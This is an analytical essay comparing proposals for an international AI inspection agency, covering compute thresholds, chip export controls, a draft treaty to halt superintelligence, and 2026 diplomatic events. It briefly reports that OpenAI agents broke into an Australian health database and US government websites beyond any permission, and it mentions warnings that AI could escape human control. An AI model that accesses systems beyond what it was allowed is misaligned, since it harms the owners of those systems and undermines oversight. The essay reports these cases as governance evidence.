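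Trager and colleagues' plan leaves inspections to national regulators. This keeps companies' secrets away from foreign officials, which should make the plan easier for the US and China to accept, but it also makes the results less convincing to others. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared the agency's inspections to a lift company's, and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote him in support of an optional service, in which the organisation would inspect companies for countries that lack a capable regulator. But his remark also counts against their plan for the largest AI powers, whose own regulators would inspect their companies.

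The organisation that Trager and his co-authors proposed would not cover AI that a state builds under its own authority for its military or intelligence services, but private companies were already building most of the leading models. The group also wanted rules for military AI. They expected these to take much longer, and hoped that civilian rules would provide practice for them.

### An inspectorate backed by chip exports

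*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that stays closer to the nuclear model. It would monitor individual companies and data centres, as the IAEA monitors individual plants. The main breach would be a secret, unsafe or insecure training run above a compute threshold of about 10^26 FLOP. The agency's staff would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety documents they promised. They would then try monitoring chips remotely, and would visit data centres only at the final stage.

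A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's findings. Members would not sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless the agency had found it compliant, much as the export rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes supply depend on inspection. At first, six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would report transfers of these chips to a registry. Later, a chain of custody would record who was responsible for each chip, and the last recorded holder would be accountable if a chip disappeared.

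Exporting countries could cut off a country's chip supply without a UN vote, so this could work faster than a referral to the Security Council. They also have more control over supply than nuclear exporters do. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Stockpiling chips would protect a country only briefly, because newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, though the country could still train models on them in the meantime.

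The weakness of chip controls is that the US and its allies could withhold chips from Saudi Arabia, but no other country could easily withhold them from the US. Belfield also expects China to stay out of the agency because of its rivalry with the US, its objections to American export controls, and Western fears of Chinese spying. He thinks an agency of US allies is more likely. Such an agency could reassure its members about one another but not about China, the country that worries many of them most.

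Belfield's position on military AI is unclear. He borrows the IAEA's mandate almost word for word but replaces its ban on helping "any military purpose" with a duty to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner". His agency would therefore not have to decide what a model is for, but the wording does not settle whether its inspectors could enter a military data centre.

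### Should one body promote AI and police it?

Belfield wants his agency to spread the benefits of AI as well as check for dangers, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work among four bodies instead:

- A commission would report on what scientists know about AI's opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
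- A governance organisation would write safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also check compliance, either alone or with industry groups.
- A public-private partnership would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.
- A research project would bring scientists together to make AI safer, much as physicists work together at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Ho and colleagues say that governments could group these functions differently. But some of the functions conflict, most clearly promotion and control, because knowledge that helps a country use a technology can also help the country misuse it. According to Trager and colleagues, some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. An AI agency could have the same problem if it gave a government a powerful model and taught the government's engineers to adapt it, then had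 to check that they had not made it dangerous. The US faced a similar conflict when one commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split that commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation.

Science and enforcement can also interfere with each other. If the same officials estimated the danger and enforced the rules, governments that disliked the rules would have a reason to attack the science. The research project would need AI companies to give its scientists access to their models, and companies would probably share less if those scientists reported to inspectors.

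The argument for keeping promotion and control in one agency is that promotion attracts members. Wasil and colleagues find that both the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate offer help with peaceful technology as an incentive to join. A country with no AI industry would gain little from an agency that only inspected. But separate bodies could offer the same incentive if the partnership shared advanced AI only with countries that the governance organisation had approved. Inspectors would then not answer to a director who was also trying to spread the technology.

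### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, warns of human extinction from superintelligence and wants governments to stop its development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the institute's researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty with notes on each article. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

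The treaty forbids or restricts activities that might lead to superintelligence.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
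| Keeping computing capacity greater than 16 H100 chips in one cluster | Allowed only at declared sites under monitoring |
| Research on better general-purpose training methods or AI chips | Restricted, and in some cases banned |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is below what some developers had already used by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the agency could allow larger training runs for purposes it judged safe, such as self-driving cars.

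Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Scher and colleagues estimate that these chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, work that now takes 16 chips would take 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 of a chip after three years, and the agency would have to monitor ordinary computers. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training.

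The treaty's restrictions on research would be the hardest part to check. Scher and his co-authors would have inspectors interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers have developed many important techniques with fewer than eight H100 chips, and the treaty would leave up to 16 unmonitored.

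The growing use of AI in research makes the agency's job harder. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer, so the treaty concentrates on preventing new training. That judgment now looks out of date because METR thinks Anthropic's July 2026 models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. So the agency would probably need to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more invasive checks. Interviews with human researchers would also reveal less if AI agents did more of the research.

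The US and China would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. This resembles the START nuclear treaties more than the IAEA. According to Wasil and colleagues, a joint American and Russian commission settled disputes under START by consensus. Members of the AI treaty would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions, but could later disrupt a dangerous project by other means. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

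The halt could last for decades, until scientists had a long record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. Scher and his co-authors accept that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence between countries. Their case for the treaty depends on the view that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that safety research could succeed within a few years, would have much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

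### One laboratory for the dangerous work

Governments could also do the most dangerous work together in one place, as the American plan of 1946 proposed for uranium and Ian Hogarth's "island" would do for superintelligence. The staff of an AI laboratory of this kind would have a leading model of their own, which would help them judge what other models could do.

Belfield proposes a joint project for the US, allied democracies and leading Western companies. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. The data centre would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford, so governments would have a reason to share the cost. Belfield prefers to compare the project to the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the US developed with its allies, though others have called such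 a project a "CERN for AI". He thinks the military importance of AI makes a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

Belfield ranks the allied project against one run by a private company and one run by a single country. He puts it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the top rankings for peacefulness and avoiding a race are the most doubtful, because China would have little reason to see its rivals' laboratory as neutral and might speed up its own work.

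Hogarth's laboratory would avoid that race because no other country could do the same research. But inspectors would still have to search the world for secret projects. Both versions would also keep the most valuable model weights in one place. That would make them easier to guard, but a single theft could give away the whole lead.

### The designs compared

| Design | What counts as a breach | Whom it inspects | Military systems | Who enforces the findings |
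|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | A government fails to adopt the standards or enforce them | National regulators, and companies if their government asks | Excluded | Other countries, through trade |
| International AI Agency with a chip agreement | A secret, unsafe or insecure training run above the threshold | Companies and data centres | Unclear | Countries that export chips |
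| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Banned training or research, or undeclared chips | Data centres, chip factories and some researchers | Included, with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites | Member states, led by the US and China |
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | The same research anywhere else | Its own projects and any possible rival | Included only if armed forces give up their own projects | Member states |

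### A training run at a defence ministry

If a defence ministry trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 5,000 H100 chips in its own data centre, the run would take 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. It would pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in both Trager's plan and the halt treaty, after about six days. The site would draw around 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

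Trager's plan fails at the first step because the ministry is building the model for military use under the state's own authority, which means it doesn't need a licence. The national regulator therefore has nothing to check. The organisation's auditors have no failure to report, so the country keeps its certificate and other countries continue to sell it chips.

Small changes to the case could bring the model back under the rules. If the ministry rented the chips from a commercial data centre, the operator would have to report that a customer was training a frontier model. Trager and colleagues also write that whether AI is civilian or military depends on how people use it. A company that later sold the ministry's model to hospitals would therefore probably need a licence, but only after the model had been trained.

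The ministry's run clearly breaches the halt treaty, because the ban covers states as well as companies. The ministry should have reported the run in advance, because even a permitted run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval first. It should also have declared the data centre, because it has more than 300 times as many chips as the treaty allows outside monitored facilities.

If the ministry has declared the site, the treaty has a good chance of stopping the training run. Sensitive sites can have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, but the agency must still be able to verify that nobody is training a banned model. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow network cables, so that the chips can answer requests but can't easily train a large model together. If the agency's technical staff still aren't satisfied, the ministry has to switch the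 chips off.

If the ministry has hidden the site, someone has to find it before it can be inspected. The drafters think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. The first clue might come from an informant or from sales records that show missing chips. The Executive Council, which can act only by consensus, would then have to approve a surprise inspection.

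If the ministry belongs to a smaller country, the US and China can agree to send inspectors and impose sanctions. If it belongs to the US or China, that government can block the Council's decision, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and then decide whether to act against a nuclear-armed rival. The treaty would have identified the breach but could not enforce the rule, much as the IAEA can't enforce its rules when a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto.

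Al Ramiah and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by building compute limits into the chips, which would stop the ministry's run without a vote. But they acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready for use, and the ministry would still have the 5,000 chips it bought without the limits.

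## Would states accept inspection by an international AI agency?

All of these designs require governments to let outsiders inspect their companies, regulators or military laboratories. Most governments accepted nuclear inspectors because they got something in return. A similar trade is harder to arrange for AI, because the countries with the most to inspect least need what an agency could offer.

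### The nuclear bargain

Under Articles II and III of the NPT, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles them to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, a commitment that mainly concerns the five members with nuclear weapons.

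Trading access to nuclear technology for inspection worked best when suppliers insisted on it. In 1975 Canada held back the sale of a power reactor to South Korea until it ratified the NPT in April. But the same year West Germany agreed to sell reactors, enrichment equipment and a plutonium extraction plant to Brazil, which stayed out of the treaty until 1998. In 1992 the main exporters finally agreed that, apart from the five nuclear-weapon states, they would sell reactors and fuel only to countries with all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2008 they made an exception for India.

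The promise of disarmament has a weaker record. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, but nearly all of that reduction came from deals between Washington and Moscow, the last of which has expired. Many governments lost patience, and 122 of them voted in 2017 to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined it.

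Some countries also wanted protection. Japan and West Germany could rely on American forces. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994 after Russia, the US and the UK promised to respect its borders, but Russia broke that promise by seizing Crimea in 2014.

### What could anyone offer for AI?

AI inspectors would have to do most of their work in the US and China, where companies train the most capable models, whereas nuclear inspectors work mostly in countries without nuclear weapons. Gomes cites estimates from 2025 that the US has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. In a 2024 count, only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

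| Offer | Who could make it | Who would want it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US and its chip-making allies | China and most other countries | Nobody can offer them to the US |
| Shared computing power | Rich governments, companies and foundations | Countries without large data centres | These countries have little to inspect |
| Access to leading models | Mainly American and Chinese developers | Countries without such developers | Free models are a partial substitute |
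| Protection from rivals' AI systems | The US and China, to each other | Both, and countries their systems might harm | Each must open its own laboratories |

Shared computing is the offer poorer countries have asked for most directly. Participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists pay for regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

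A pool of 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, before the building and electricity. Suppose it runs a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token, at a tenth of the speed assumed earlier for training:

(1,000 × 4 × 10^13) ÷ 10^12 = 40,000 tokens per second

That is about 3.5 billion tokens a day, or roughly 12,000 for each person in Barbados. An agency could run the pool itself, so it would know what the chips were doing without a separate inspection. Even at full training speed, the pool would need 290 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it would be poorly suited to building a frontier model in secret. This would be a good trade for Barbados, but it would do little to make the leading AI developers safer.

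Access to a particular model loses its value quickly. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. An agency would therefore have to keep offering newer models, preferably on its own servers, because it could cut off a government that broke the rules but could not take back chips or downloaded weights. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more AI use where auditors can see it, though he would rather leave models open and put the safeguards in the chips.

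Protection is the only thing an agency could offer that is likely to interest the US, and smaller countries need it too. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, and then through a public mailbox, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). A guarantee of prompt warning would have helped Australia, and OpenAI could easily have given one.

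### One government already licenses the chips

Access to the best AI chips already comes with conditions, but the US government alone sets them. American export law covers chips made in Taiwan because their manufacture depends on American technology. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of that route. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). US officials are therefore controlling who uses a chip as well as where it goes. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November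 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Those licences could support a bargain in which countries accept inspection in exchange for chips. One US approval scheme already makes regular reports a condition of getting chips. An international version would need the US to promise that any country that passed inspection, including China, could buy them. At present the US uses its export controls to keep China behind, and it can tighten them whenever it likes. Two weeks after the November rule took effect, Congress was considering stricter ones, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). A Chinese government that accepted inspectors would therefore have little assurance that the chips would keep coming.

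### Guterres's deadline and the Bridgetown summit

AI has become a standard subject at the United Nations. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 23 November, at the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks. He wanted independent oversight to back the framework, and suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the US and China compete for the lead. Guterres will also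 not be in office to enforce the deadline, because his successor takes over in January 2027.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

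Together, Guterres and the summit called for oversight and access, but Xinhua reported no proposal to make either a condition of the other. Mottley's wish for countries to use AI on their own terms could conflict with inspection. Some governments have similarly resented nuclear safeguards as an intrusion on their right to nuclear energy.

### Does the new organisation in Shanghai have inspectors?

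China has gone further than the UN in creating an institution. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended the signing. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

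Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the agreement, which sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The organisation will promote cooperation and global governance, and aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary mentions no inspectors, duty to declare data centres or penalties.

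Aims like these do not give inspectors a right of entry. The IAEA's Statute also has broad aims, including a contribution to "peace, health and prosperity", but its inspectors get their powers from a separate article and from each state's safeguards agreement. Unless the Shanghai agreement has detailed articles of that kind, its members have not accepted inspection by signing it. On the public evidence, the organisation is closer to the part of the IAEA that promotes nuclear technology.

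If China used the organisation to share chips and models without conditions, members would also have less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for the same technology elsewhere. Nuclear exporters had this problem in 1975, when Brazil found a supplier that did not require it to join the NPT.

### The American refusal

The US has been the clearest about what it will not accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions at that meeting as opposite.

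President Trump gave a reason six days later, telling reporters he had not wanted to do much with China because the US was ahead. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He had, however, just agreed with Xi to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Trump's question applies to every offer in the table, because a country that thinks it is winning has little to gain from chips, computing power or models it already has. It would accept inspection only if it feared its rival's systems, or its own, more than it valued the freedom to work unobserved.

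Other governments are more willing. The leaders who joined Finland and Norway's call asked for independent evaluators to have access to frontier models. But most of them would be opening other countries' companies to inspection, which is much easier for a government to accept than inspection of its own companies.

### What the company heads told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, France, as the Security Council's president for that month, called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject was within the Council's remit because AI spreads dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry.

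Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face were due to brief the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from the three companies briefed the Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Görgen writes that the developers asked governments for rules. Yoshua Bengio, who has no company to defend, called more specifically for governments to license frontier AI and said AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

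### What they signed at the White House

Six days later, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
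2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the work.

The first layer bans breaking into outside systems, a rule that an international agency could use. The third layer brings outsiders into the company, so the signatories have accepted some inspection in principle.

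The findings then go to the company's own board. Görgen points out that no public authority receives them or can impose a penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise found no enforcement mechanism. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". But the four layers concern each company's own models and give no company the right to check another's.

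Trump also told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. METR's uncertain reviews of Anthropic show that he is right about the difficulty. But it is a strange argument against public inspectors, because the accord he had just signed relies on outside auditors to do much the same job.

A defender of the accord could call it a first step. According to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a more permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would, among other things, define how companies report incidents. According to Görgen, Altman told his staff that the developers would have to create it without the government. The plan resembles Hassabis's proposal for a body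 like FINRA, except that FINRA is supervised by a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted more than this in the Paris Declaration. Its signatories promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format. However, the main authority for both companies would be American, and the US did not sign. The companies seem willing to accept more public oversight than their government wants to provide, but their willingness has not been tested.

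### Grossi's doubts

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was not a great supporter of "what some call AI governance". He thought the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the US, and he asked how anyone could group all of that together and pretend to be managing it.

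Grossi knows better than almost anyone what inspectors can do, so his doubts deserve attention. His doubts apply best to an agency that would oversee all of AI. IAEA safeguards concentrate on a few materials and the plants that handle them, not on all of nuclear science. An AI agency that checked only training runs above a compute threshold would deal with a small number of companies.

The agency's headline described Grossi as opposing global control of AI, but he also asked for a practical approach based on common criteria. He wanted to work with the leading AI companies to get "certain minimum guarantees", as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Grossi did not explain who would check that the companies kept those guarantees.

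### Is AI too easy to get?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) attacks the bargain more directly. It describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which gives some countries nuclear material for energy and denies it to those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but the essay argues that nothing in AI does. People smuggle chips, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms mean developers need fewer chips.

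The evidence since then is mixed. Moonshot's reported fears suggest that access to chips still limits Chinese developers. But Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Although this is a tiny share of the world's supply, the chips could together train a model above the EU's threshold in about two months at the speed assumed earlier. The US probably has a strong bargaining position now that will weaken as China's chip industry improves, so if it intends to negotiate, it has reason to do so early.

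The essay also argues that a country either has a bomb or doesn't, while a slightly better AI model gives a slightly larger advantage. That makes it harder to say what a government would be giving up. But arms control has dealt with matters of degree before. New START, for example, limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

The essay recommends using existing institutions and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), rather than an IAEA for AI. Both already do some outside checking, and Trager and colleagues based their plan for certifying countries on ICAO. The essay is therefore a better argument against rationing AI than against inspecting it.

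Gomes agrees with much of the sceptics' case, including on the limits of export controls, but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants a multilateral body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, so that countries can use open models under safeguards that others can verify. AI Frontiers has also published the case for inspection. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a deal need not wait for cheat-proof technology, because the US and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

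### Letting a rival's inspectors in

The Cold War offers a precedent for comprehensive access between two rivals. For four decades, Soviet governments treated most proposals for inspectors on their soil as a cover for spying. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted inspections of military exercises, and the next year it signed the treaty that banned the SS-20 missile. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years from 1988 and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

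The US and the Soviet Union each accepted the other's inspectors so that it could send its own, not in return for technology. Both had thousands of weapons, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. The US and China have less in common on AI, because the US thinks it is ahead and China could reasonably suspect that an agreement would keep it behind.

The American government has its own reason to want more warning. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered it. A Chinese company's agents could do the same, and Washington has no right to be told. The two governments could agree to report such break-ins through the incident channel they announced in September, and neither would have to admit an inspector.
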